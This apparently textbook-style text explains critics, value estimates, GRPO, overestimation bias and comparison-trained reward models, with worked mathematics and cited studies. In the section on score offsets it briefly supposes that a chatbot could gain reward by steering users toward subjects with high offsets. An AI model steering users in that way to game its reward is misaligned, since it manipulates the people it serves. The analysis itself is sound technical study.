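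## Value heads and critics in reinforcement learning

An engine's percentage describes the games of particular players, and a critic's estimate is likewise specific to one player, the policy in training. The critic, often through a value head, predicts each state's expected return, which is the average total reward if the policy continues from there.

When a language model learns to solve mathematics problems, the state is the problem plus the text so far. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the expected return is the chance that this model, continuing from this point, will get the right answer. A critic's output of 0.7 therefore means a 70% chance of success, whereas the scores in Pollack and Blair's backgammon network had no such definite meaning. That chance depends on the model as much as the problem, so a critic may be right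 to give 0.05 to a nearly finished proof if the model usually makes a mistake at the end.

### How a critic learns

The simplest way to train a critic is regression on returns. The policy writes a complete answer, a program checks it, and training reduces the squared gap between the critic's estimate at each point and the return G that followed. AlphaZero's value head learns by the same rule, and in both cases the best estimate is the average return. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the critic's best estimate is 0.7 at a point where 70 percent of the policy's continuations succeed.

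A critic can also learn from its own later estimates, which is known as bootstrapping. The target is then r + γV(s′), as in temporal-difference learning. This target is less noisy than the final result because it doesn't depend on everything that happens after the next step, but it includes any error in V(s′).

Both methods train the critic to predict, so its output is closer to a forecast than any other number in these systems. However, the correct prediction changes during training because every update changes the policy. If the policy's success rate on some type of problem rises from 40 to 60 percent during training, a critic whose estimate was exactly right at the start will be 20 points too low at the end unless it keeps learning.

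### Why a good policy does not certify its critic

One might expect a policy that learned with a critic's help to be proof that the critic was accurate. The mathematics of the policy update shows otherwise. In the basic method, each action a in state s changes the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

∇log π(a|s) · (G − b(s))

The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. The baseline b(s) is the critic's estimate, so actions that lead to better returns than the critic predicted become more likely. On average over the policy's actions, the baseline contributes

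Σ_a π(a|s)·∇log π(a|s)·b(s) = b(s)·Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = b(s)·∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π·∇log π = ∇π. The second uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline therefore drops out of the expected update, whatever its value. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues prove this in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) for any baseline that depends only on what happened before the action.

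Suppose a policy picks between two moves with equal probability, and the first always wins while the second always loses. If a single parameter sets the odds through the softmax rule, the gradient of the chosen move's log-probability with respect to that parameter is +0.5 for the first move and −0.5 for the second. The table shows the update for three critics.

| Critic's estimate | Update after the winning move | Update after the losing move | Average |
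|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

The third critic predicts a return of 10 in a game where the highest possible return is 1, but the policy still moves in the right direction on average. The individual updates are much noisier, so training needs more games. A strong policy is therefore evidence that its critic didn't add too much noise for the policy to learn in the games available, which is a much weaker claim than that the critic is accurate.

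The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action, even indirectly. Schulman and colleagues warn against updating the critic on a batch of experience before using it to judge the same batch. In the extreme case, the critic would fit the batch perfectly, every outcome would match its prediction, and the policy would stop learning. The identity is also exact only for the basic update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard actor-critic method for language models, cuts off large increases in an action's probability when the advantage is positive and large decreases when it is negative. A critic whose estimates are far too high or too low can flip the advantage's sign and so affect what the policy learns.

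### Where bootstrapping removes the protection

The protection also fails when the critic's later estimates replace the actual return. The one-step estimate of an action's advantage is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last term is a baseline, so errors in it average out. Errors in V(s′) don't average out, because s′ depends on the action. Suppose one action leads to a state from which the policy wins 60 percent of the time, and another to a state from which it wins 50 percent. If the critic gives these states values of 0.5 and 0.7, training will favour the worse action, and collecting more games won't help unless the critic improves.

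Even a constant error can cause harm. If a critic's estimates are all 0.2 too high, the error cancels for actions that continue the episode, since it appears in both V(s′) and V(s). An action that ends the episode has no next state to evaluate, so only the −V(s) term contains the error, and ending looks 0.2 worse than it is. A language model trained this way could learn to keep writing when it should stop.

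Generalized advantage estimation, introduced by Schulman and colleagues, lets the designer choose how much to rely on the critic. It takes a weighted average of estimates that use one actual reward, two actual rewards and so on, with the critic estimating the rewards that remain. A parameter λ sets the weights. When λ is 1, the method uses only the actual return and a baseline, so the expected update is correct even if the critic is wrong. When λ is 0, it uses only the one-step estimate. Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than noise, because unlimited data would remove noise but not bias. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually gave the best results, so relying partly on a moderately accurate critic helped despite the bias it introduced.

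For a given λ, training relies more on the critic when episodes are longer. At λ = 0.95, the actual return has a weight of about 60 percent when ten steps remain, but only 0.6 percent when a hundred remain. Training on a long chain of reasoning at this setting would depend almost entirely on the critic's value estimates for the next few steps.

### Training without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no learned critic at all. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

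A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ_r

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r is its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and σ_r is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in a good step of an answer that later goes wrong. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

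The group average is a kind of value estimate, since it estimates the policy's chance of solving the problem from the start. It is an observed frequency, though, and training discards it after the update. It also includes the reward of the answer under judgement, which seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. The damage is slight, because with eight answers

r_i − r̄ = (7/8)·(r_i − average of the other seven)

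and the average of the other seven is a valid baseline. The factor of 7/8 only shortens the step. Dividing by σ_r has a larger effect, since it gives some problems more weight than others, and a variant known as Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

Models trained with GRPO can become very good at mathematics, although this training never compares a forecast with a result. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) says that open-source developers largely gave up critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. Critics have since come back into use, and *S3AC* (2026) reports training with one at a scale of 397 billion parameters.

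Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. They tested three versions of PPO, adjusting λ to the length of each episode so that the actual return had a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51 at the first step. The lower this weight, the more PPO relied on its critic. PPO generally did better with small batches, where the critic's noise reduction matters most. On mathematics problems, at batches of about 1,000 answers, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic but only matched the other two. The theory predicts this if the critics were biased, since a larger batch averages out GRPO's noise but not a critic's errors. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with episodes of 200 steps, the two PPO versions that relied less on their critics still led at the largest batch, 65,536 episodes.

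### Dueling networks

Prediction training fixes the number that it compares with outcomes, but it need not fix the parts from which the network builds that number. The network in Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has two streams, one for the value of the state and one for the advantage of each action. The obvious way to combine them is

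Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)

Training constrains only the sum of V(s) and each action's advantage. Adding 10 to V(s) and subtracting 10 from every advantage leaves every Q unchanged, so the output labelled V can be far from the state's value. The plain sum also performed poorly in practice. The table shows two remedies for a state whose three actions have Q values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2.

| How the network combines the streams | V(s) | Advantages |
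|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | anything, for example 10.5 | −9.8, −9.9, −10.3 |
| Shift the advantages so that the highest is zero | 0.7 | 0, −0.1, −0.5 |
| Shift the advantages so that their average is zero | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 |

The designers chose the last version because it made training more stable, although they acknowledge that V and A then lose their original meaning. In the example, V(s) is 0.5, which is the expected return of an agent that picks its next action at random and plays properly after that. The actual agent would win 70 percent of the time. Anyone reading the value stream as a forecast has to know which version the network uses. The agent's behaviour won't reveal this, because its choice of action depends only on the advantages.

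### How accurate critics of language models are

A language model's critic is unusually easy to check because the model can restart from any point in its own text. Researchers can have the model finish a partial answer many times and compare the critic's estimate with the fraction of attempts that succeed. With 256 continuations, the standard error of that fraction is at most about three percentage points.

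In *VinePPO* (2025, first released in 2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues ran this check on a PPO critic for DeepSeekMath 7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the best measured chance of success. For most of training, the critic did little better than a random pick. It also made larger errors later in a solution and sometimes gave high values to partial answers that almost never succeeded.

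Yet this critic scored well on the standard measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that a critic's estimates account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. Both results are possible because the problems differ so much in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of its problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. A critic that assigns 0.95 to every step in the easy problems and 0.05 to every step in the hard ones has an explained variance of 0.81, even though its estimates don't distinguish between steps of the same solution.

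TD-Gammon had the opposite fault. Its value estimates had large errors, but they still ranked moves well. It used these estimates to choose its moves, whereas a PPO critic never chooses a token, so the critic's failure to rank next steps doesn't show up directly in what the model writes.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with sampling. At each step of a solution, it runs nine extra continuations by default and uses their average success as the value. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, with a standard error of up to 17 percentage points. VinePPO picked out the best of the five next steps much more reliably than the critic, and the models it trained reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the computing time, even with the extra sampling.

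### Why estimates stay flat within an answer

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Its critic became better during training at telling successful answers from unsuccessful ones, but its estimates barely moved within an answer, even where the measured chance of success changed sharply. They trace this partly to the way training uses a single result. If an answer has T points with estimates v_t, whose average is v̄, and the final reward is R, the loss for that answer is

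(1/T)·Σ(v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T)·Σ(v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. Suppose a correct answer has two points, with estimates of 0.3 and 0.9. The loss is 0.16 + 0.09, or 0.25. Estimating 0.6 at both points would lower the loss to 0.16, even if 0.3 and 0.9 were the true chances.

This is consistent with the earlier result that squared error is lowest at the true chance. If the critic were trained on thousands of answers that passed through the same two points, many of those at the first point would fail, and predictions of 0.3 and 0.9 would have the lowest loss overall. But the same half-finished answer almost never appears twice in training. The critic has to generalise from one result per answer, and predicting the same value throughout an answer is an easy way to fit such data. Neighbouring points also differ by only one token, so they change the critic's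 weights in nearly the same way, and a thousand training examples from one answer contain much less information than a thousand independent examples would.

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, trains the critic on only a few widely spaced points in each answer. With three points per answer, the squared error fell by 36 percent at the 30 percent mark of an answer, by 11 percent at the 60 percent mark and by 21 percent at the 90 percent mark. They also saw the flattening outside language, in a simple maze game called FrozenLake, where it grew worse as they enlarged the maze without changing the training.

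### Two attempts to build better critics

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested only whether a critic's estimates move in the same direction as the chance of success. They measured that chance at nine points in each answer, using 128 continuations per point, and compared its changes between neighbouring points with the changes in the critic's estimates. A PPO critic for Qwen3-8B-Base got the direction right 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last, while random guessing would score 50 percent. Sampling error in the measured chances would pull agreement towards 50 percent, so it can't explain a score below that. In one answer, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and its measured chance of success dropped by 99 percentage points while the critic's estimate rose by nearly 4.

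Their own design, TPPO, starts from Bayes' rule. Each new token multiplies the odds of success by

Pr(token | the answer succeeds) / Pr(token | the answer fails)

If the odds of success are even and the next token is twice as likely in successful answers as in failing ones, the chance of success rises from 50 to 67 percent. If the token after that is four times as likely in failing answers, the chance falls to 33 percent. Each ratio multiplies the odds, so the logarithms of the ratios can be added. TPPO's critic therefore produces one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total to a probability. Like an ordinary critic, it learns only from the final result, and its numbers are not guaranteed to match the logarithms of the true ratios.

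When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed, TPPO's critic got the direction right 52.7 percent of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 50.7 percent for an ordinary critic with the same loss function. Yet policies trained with TPPO scored higher on mathematics tests than those trained with PPO, by 7.0 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 for an 8-billion-parameter one. When the policy and critic trained together, TPPO's critic had a larger lead in predicting direction, 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, and its advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 points more often. The gain in test scores would still be a poor guide to how well the critic follows a chain of reasoning.

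*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces πPPO, a method that gives the critic information the policy doesn't have. The policy writes eight answers to each problem. When the critic evaluates one of them, it also receives two of the others with their marks, normally one correct and one incorrect. These two answers don't depend on the token the policy is about to write, so the critic's estimate remains a valid baseline.

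Liang and colleagues tested the critics' estimates against 256 continuations from each point. Each critic had to pick, from partial answers to the same problem, the one with the best chance of success. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, πPPO's critic scored about 50 at the last point measured, and PPO's about 15. Given one partial answer that went on to succeed and one that went on to fail, πPPO's critic ranked the successful one higher 94 percent of the time, and PPO's did so 78 percent of the time. Both critics had difficulty predicting how the chance of success changed from one step to the next. In the two most common kinds of reasoning step, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was about 0.2 for πPPO and near zero for PPO.

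Extra information improved the critic more than extra size did. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters that could read the marked answers had an explained variance of 0.655, compared with 0.446 for a critic with 4 billion parameters that couldn't. Removing the marks eliminated most of the gain in the policy's test scores.

The critic estimates the same quantity whether or not it reads the marked answers, because for a fixed policy the other attempts are independent samples and don't affect the true chance of success from a given point. The marked answers improve its forecasts because it no longer has to work out the problem by itself. The better forecasts are therefore available only where someone can supply marked attempts, as in training, and not when a user brings a new problem.

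| Method | What it changed | Test | Ordinary critic | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Replaced the critic with sampled continuations | Best of five next steps | near chance | well above chance |
| SP³O | Trained the critic at a few spaced points | Squared error within answers | baseline | 11 to 36% lower |
| TPPO | Made the critic add up one number per token | Direction of change, fixed policy | 50.7% | 52.7% |
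| πPPO | Showed the critic other marked answers | Best partial answer (guessing = 0) | about 15 | about 50 |

The level of the ordinary critics' estimates was not reliable either. At the last point Liang and colleagues measured, PPO's mean squared error was about 0.15, a typical error of 39 percentage points. A critic that always output 0.5 could never be off by more than 50 points. For πPPO the typical error was about 22 points. The loss function determines what a critic estimates, but the estimate can remain far from its target when each situation comes up only once, as happened with these critics. A rise in an ordinary critic's estimate from 0.6 to 0.7 in the middle of an answer is hardly any evidence that the last step helped.

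### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

When an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the agent's estimates are right on average. Suppose an agent has ten options whose true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It estimates each value with an independent error from the same distribution and picks the option with the highest estimate.

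The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The estimates have a variance of 2, because value and error each contribute 1, so the highest of ten estimates averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. Because value and error contribute equally, half of any estimate is error on average, and the option with the highest estimate is worth an average of 1.09.

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
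| Highest estimate | 2.18 |
| True value of the option with the highest estimate | 1.09 |
| True value of the best option | 1.54 |
| True value of an option picked at random | 0 |

Picking the highest estimate is still the right decision, since no other use of this information would earn more than 1.09 on average. But the chosen option's estimate is twice what the option is worth. This happens because the agent tends to choose options it has overestimated, even though each estimate was unbiased before the choice.

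The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Their *Correction to* that paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises some of its figures but confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. When one option is clearly the best, it can be chosen without a lucky error in its estimate.

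The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before choosing. If values have mean 0 and variance σ_v², and errors have variance σ_e², the expected true value of an option with estimate x is

x · σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

In the example, this halves every estimate, so the winner's estimate is now 1.09, which is what it is worth. The curse disappears whenever each estimate equals the expected true value given everything the agent has seen. Picking the highest estimate uses no further information, so that estimate still equals the expected true value of the option picked.

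Halving every estimate leaves the choice unchanged, but shrinking noisier estimates more than others can change it. Suppose true values have variance 1, option A has an estimate of 2.0 with error variance 3, and option B has an estimate of 1.5 with error variance 0.5. After shrinking, A's estimate is 0.5 and B's is 1.0, so the agent should switch to B.

Prediction training can teach a network to shrink its estimates without anyone working out the formula. If options with an estimate of 2 turn out to be worth 1 on average, squared error falls when the network lowers the estimate to 1. This requires training data with enough such outcomes, including outcomes for the kind of option the agent ends up choosing.

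### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning is prone to the same bias, and it also feeds the bias back into training. The method moves Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ·max_b Q(s′,b)

which takes the highest estimate for the next state at face value. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that this needs no randomness, only errors. If m actions all have the same true value and their estimates are right on average, with a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With two actions worth 0.5 each and estimates of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the maximum is too high by 0.1.

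Bootstrapping makes the error grow. Suppose a state has ten equally good actions, and each estimate has a random error anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.082 on average. That excess goes into the target for the previous state, where taking the maximum again adds more. With γ at 0.99 and fresh errors from the same range at every step, the total overestimate could approach 8.

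Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, trained on different experience, and uses one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. In the example with ten options, a second estimate with independent error would average 1.09 for the winner, which is what the winner is worth. But the best option is worth 1.54, so 1.09 is too low as an estimate of the best available value. This is why van Hasselt warns in *Double Q-learning* that the method can underestimate.

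van Hasselt and colleagues tested the idea on Atari games with DQN, a deep network trained by Q-learning. They compared the network's estimates with the returns its best policy actually earned. DQN's estimates were consistently too high in the six games they show, in some cases vastly so. Their version, Double DQN, lets the current network pick the action and an older copy of it supply the value, and its estimates came much closer to the true returns.

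Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that an equal overestimate for every action would not have affected play. But the errors differed between states and actions, and in the two games with the most extreme overestimates, DQN's scores dropped when the overestimation began. Accuracy therefore mattered for choice here, because wrong values entered the targets for other values. Double DQN still overestimates because it uses an older copy of its network, which shares many of the network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explicitly trained two Q-functions instead. Their method reduced the overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

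Training a PPO critic does not introduce this bias, because the critic predicts the current policy's return and its training target contains no maximum. The bias can reappear if someone uses the critic to pick the highest-scoring of several answers and then reads that answer's score as its probability of being correct.

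## Reward models and search rankers trained on comparisons

A critic learns to predict rewards, but for many requests, such as drafting a letter, no program can check the answer and supply a reward. Developers then use a reward model, which gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). In comparison training, the usual method, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt and the model learns to score that answer higher.

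Turning scores into predictions about such choices takes an assumption about how people choose. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, suppose that each answer has a true value, that each annotator misjudges it by some random amount, and that the annotator then picks whichever answer seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is

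P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so the loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the annotator preferred and y_l the other one. If the scores are 2 apart, the loss is 0.13 when the annotator picked the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 when they picked the lower. This is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the predicted preference, so comparison training with this loss is also a kind of prediction training. What it trains as a prediction is the gap between two scores.

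It leaves the level of the scores free. If c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt,

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

and the loss does not change, even if every prompt has a different c(x). This is the same free offset as in a softmax policy, with prompts in place of states.

### One gap at two levels

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 4 and 2 to two answers to one prompt, and −1 and −3 to two answers to another. The gap is 2 for each prompt, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the first answer 88 percent of the time in both cases. But a filter that keeps every answer scoring above zero would keep both answers to the first prompt and neither answer to the second. Adding 5 to the second prompt's scores would let both of its answers through without changing how well the model fits the training data, which only compares answers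 to the same prompt.

The score of 4 on its own therefore has no fixed meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that such scores need a further calibration step before they can be used to route requests or block unsafe answers. If the model fits, however, the gap of 2 is the log-odds that an annotator from the same pool prefers one answer to the other. It still only predicts preference, so 88 percent of annotators may prefer the more fluent answer even when both are wrong.

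It is harder to judge whether the 4 can be compared with the −1. Training never tested this comparison, but the same weights produce all the scores, so the scores may carry some information across prompts. Sun and colleagues point out how much reward models depend on this sharing. The public site Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, had ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot. In typical training data for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison, so its score has to depend almost entirely on features it shares with other answers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on new comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to, not by its raw scores.

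### When no score can fit

Even within one prompt, scores can represent people's preferences only if the gaps between them add up. If people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C 73 percent of the time, the score gap in each pair is 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, so people should prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73 percent of the time, no three scores can match all three percentages.

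*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general test: Bradley-Terry scores can match the comparisons exactly if and only if the log-odds around every closed loop add up to zero. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Disagreement between people can produce a worse case. If one annotator ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so they predict an even split on every pair.

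Xing's own explanation for cycles is that some differences are easier to notice than others. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

η + β·Δ

where Δ is the difference in value that a careful annotator would find, β measures how much of it people notice, and η covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the scores are simply the true values in different units. If β varies, the ranking itself can come out wrong. Suppose A is the best answer, but its advantages are subtle, while C has a flaw that everyone sees when it stands next to B. People prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent of the time, and B to C 88 percent of the time. A wins both of its comparisons. Yet with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, because B's large margin over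 C pulls B's score up. A policy trained on these scores would learn to produce B.

Under the same model, a vote may be even because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that hardly anyone notices. Collecting more votes of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate value, attention and habit without further assumptions. A gap of zero is therefore weak evidence of equal quality when errors are hard to spot, as in a long proof.

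To see whether cycles occur in practice, Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs of chatbots. The part of the log-odds that no scores could represent made up 4.2 percent of the total, measured in squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average, and would reach 4.2 percent less than one time in a hundred. The cycles are therefore probably real but small, and replacing the votes with the best scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. Xing acknowledges that the votes pool many prompts and many people, which can produce cycles even when everyone is paying attention. The votes also rank chatbots by their average performance, so they are only indirect evidence about the answers to a single prompt.

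### How well the gaps predict preferences

If the gap is a forecast, we can check it. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models of several designs, built on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It tests them on RewardBench, where each prompt has a better and a worse answer. The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10, so the predicted preference probabilities were off by less than ten percentage points on average.

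This result is moderately good, but it is partly easy to get because the test counts each pair in both orders, so a model that always predicted 50 percent would have an error of zero. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50 percent, and their more confident predictions were slightly overconfident. The developers had also rejected settings with an error above 0.05 on a validation set, so the figures come from models chosen partly for being calibrated.

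Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, checked models on RewardBench 2, which offers four answers to each prompt, one of them correct. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

The offset cancels here too. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This link was strongest for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in the last two can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less well.

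The offset causes trouble when developers try to measure a reward model's uncertainty. A common method trains several scoring networks and treats the spread of their scores as doubt. If one network gives two answers 4 and 2 and another gives them 14 and 12, the networks agree completely about which answer people prefer and how often, yet their scores for each answer differ by 10. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty to the training loss,

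γ·(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

with a small weight γ, which pulls the average score for each pair towards zero. This makes the networks comparable with one another. It does so by convention, however, and pulls a prompt with two excellent answers and a prompt with two terrible ones towards the same average.

### The reward inside a DPO model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

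r(x, y) = λ·log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ·log Z(x)

π is the language model during training, π_ref is the same model before training, λ is the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. When this reward goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, the last term cancels. What remains depends only on probabilities that the language model computes anyway, so training can adjust them directly.

After training, the model can be used to score answers. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute, so the usable score, or implicit reward, is the first term alone. For example, suppose λ is 1 and each of the two prompts from before has only two possible answers, equally likely before training. If the true rewards are 4 and 2, log Z(x) is 3.43, and the implicit rewards are 0.57 and −1.43. If the true rewards are −1 and −3, log Z(x) is −1.57, and the implicit rewards are again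 0.57 and −1.43. A filter at zero now keeps one answer to each prompt. The implicit reward measures how an answer compares with what the original model tends to write for that prompt, so it can't be used to tell which prompt had the better answers.

When a prompt has only two possible answers, their probabilities must add up to one, which fixes both implicit rewards. Real prompts have countless possible answers, so comparing two of them constrains only the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose each had a probability of 1 percent before training. Raising the preferred answer to 8.8 percent and the other to 1.2 percent makes their implicit rewards differ by about 2, and so does lowering them to 0.88 and 0.12 percent. The loss on this comparison is the same in both cases, but the preferred answer's implicit reward is +2.2 in the first and −0.13 in the second. A negative implicit reward therefore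 doesn't show that people disliked an answer.

### Which uses cancel the offset

An offset does no harm when a reward model is used to train a chatbot, which is its most common use. Adding c(x) to every reward for a prompt x changes the objective by the same amount whatever the policy does, so the best policy stays the same. The offset does matter in uses that compare a score with a fixed number or with scores for other prompts.

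| Use of the scores | Effect of adding 5 to every score for one prompt |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to the prompt | None |
| GRPO | None, because the group's average rises by 5 too |
| PPO | None once the critic has learned the new level |
| Clipping scores to a fixed range | Gaps can shrink: with a limit of 3, scores of 4 and 2 become 3 and 2 |
| Weighting training examples by e^r | The prompt's examples count 148 times as much |
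| Keeping all answers above a threshold | More of the prompt's answers pass |
| Giving a fixed reward for declining to answer | Declining becomes less attractive on this prompt |

Even in ordinary training, the offsets are guaranteed to cancel only if the policy has no influence over which prompt comes next. In a conversation, the chatbot's first answer affects what the user writes next. If a reward model scores each turn separately and training adds up the scores, the offset for the user's second message becomes part of the reward for the first answer. The chatbot could then get more reward by steering users towards subjects that happen to have high offsets.

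### Selecting answers from many prompts

Developers often use reward models as filters, for instance to keep the best 30 percent of a large pool of answers as training data. This requires comparing scores across prompts, which the standard benchmarks don't test. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how well this filtering works. Their main pool came from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool held four answers to each of 378 prompts, and each reward model kept the 454 answers it scored highest.

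Six open reward models selected answers with an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33. Choosing at random would have given 2.83, and choosing by the ratings themselves would have given 3.73. The raw scores were therefore informative across prompts, even though three of the six models had learned only from comparisons.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed the level of each prompt's scores. They had two other language models write twelve reference answers to each prompt, and subtracted their average score from every score for that prompt. This doesn't change the ranking of answers within a prompt. If the levels had been arbitrary, removing them should have improved the selection, but the selection got worse for all six models.

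| Reward model | Trained on | Selected answers replaced | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 50% | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | comparisons | 50% | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B | comparisons | 38% | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | ratings | 31% | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 28% | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | −0.07 |

The change in rating equals the share of answers replaced times the difference in quality between the new answers and the ones they replaced. For the first model, half the answers were replaced. The new answers averaged 2.65 and the ones they replaced averaged 3.31, so the rating fell by 0.33. Subtracting the references meant that fewer of the selected answers came from prompts with good answers and more came from prompts with poor ones.

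The two models that lost most had learned from comparisons, so the offset that their training left free had taken on useful values, probably because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. If clear, complete answers win comparisons within prompts, the network learns to score clarity and completeness, and it then gives high scores to all the answers to a prompt if they are all clear and complete. Performance also fell on a test of instruction-following, where the share of selected answers that obeyed every instruction dropped by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a test of news summaries, five of the six models had a similar loss.

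But the score levels also reflect much that is unrelated to quality. Differences between prompts accounted for 26 percent of the variation in HelpSteer's human ratings, but for 45 to 65 percent of the variation in the scores of 18 models. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet prompt differences still accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six main models' scores. As a result, thresholds set on HelpSteer did not carry over well to HelpSteer2. A threshold that kept 30 percent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46 to 60 percent of the answers in HelpSteer2.

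Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe other recent work that approaches the offset differently. Hasanaliyev and co-authors (2026) predict a prompt's average reward from the prompt alone and use the prediction to decide which language model should answer. Landesberg (2026) splits a judge's agreement with quality labels into agreement between prompts and agreement within them. A judge that only recognised easy prompts could agree well overall and still pick badly among answers to the same prompt, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Peng and co-authors (2026) tried to make scores comparable by training their reward model, WildReward, on labels of user satisfaction from real conversations. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, the answers it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models, so its training gave no visible advantage on this pool.

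### Training on ratings

The most direct way to fix the level is to train on ratings, because then the number itself has a target. Suppose n answers to a prompt have scores r_j and ratings h_j, with averages r̄ and h̄, and let e_j = r_j − h_j be the errors, with average ē. The squared error splits into two parts:

(1/n)·Σ(r_j − h_j)² = (1/n)·Σ(e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

The first part measures errors in the gaps between answers' scores, and the second measures the error in their overall level. If two answers rated 3 and 1 get scores of 4 and 2, the first part is zero and the second is 1, an error that could not show up in training on comparisons.

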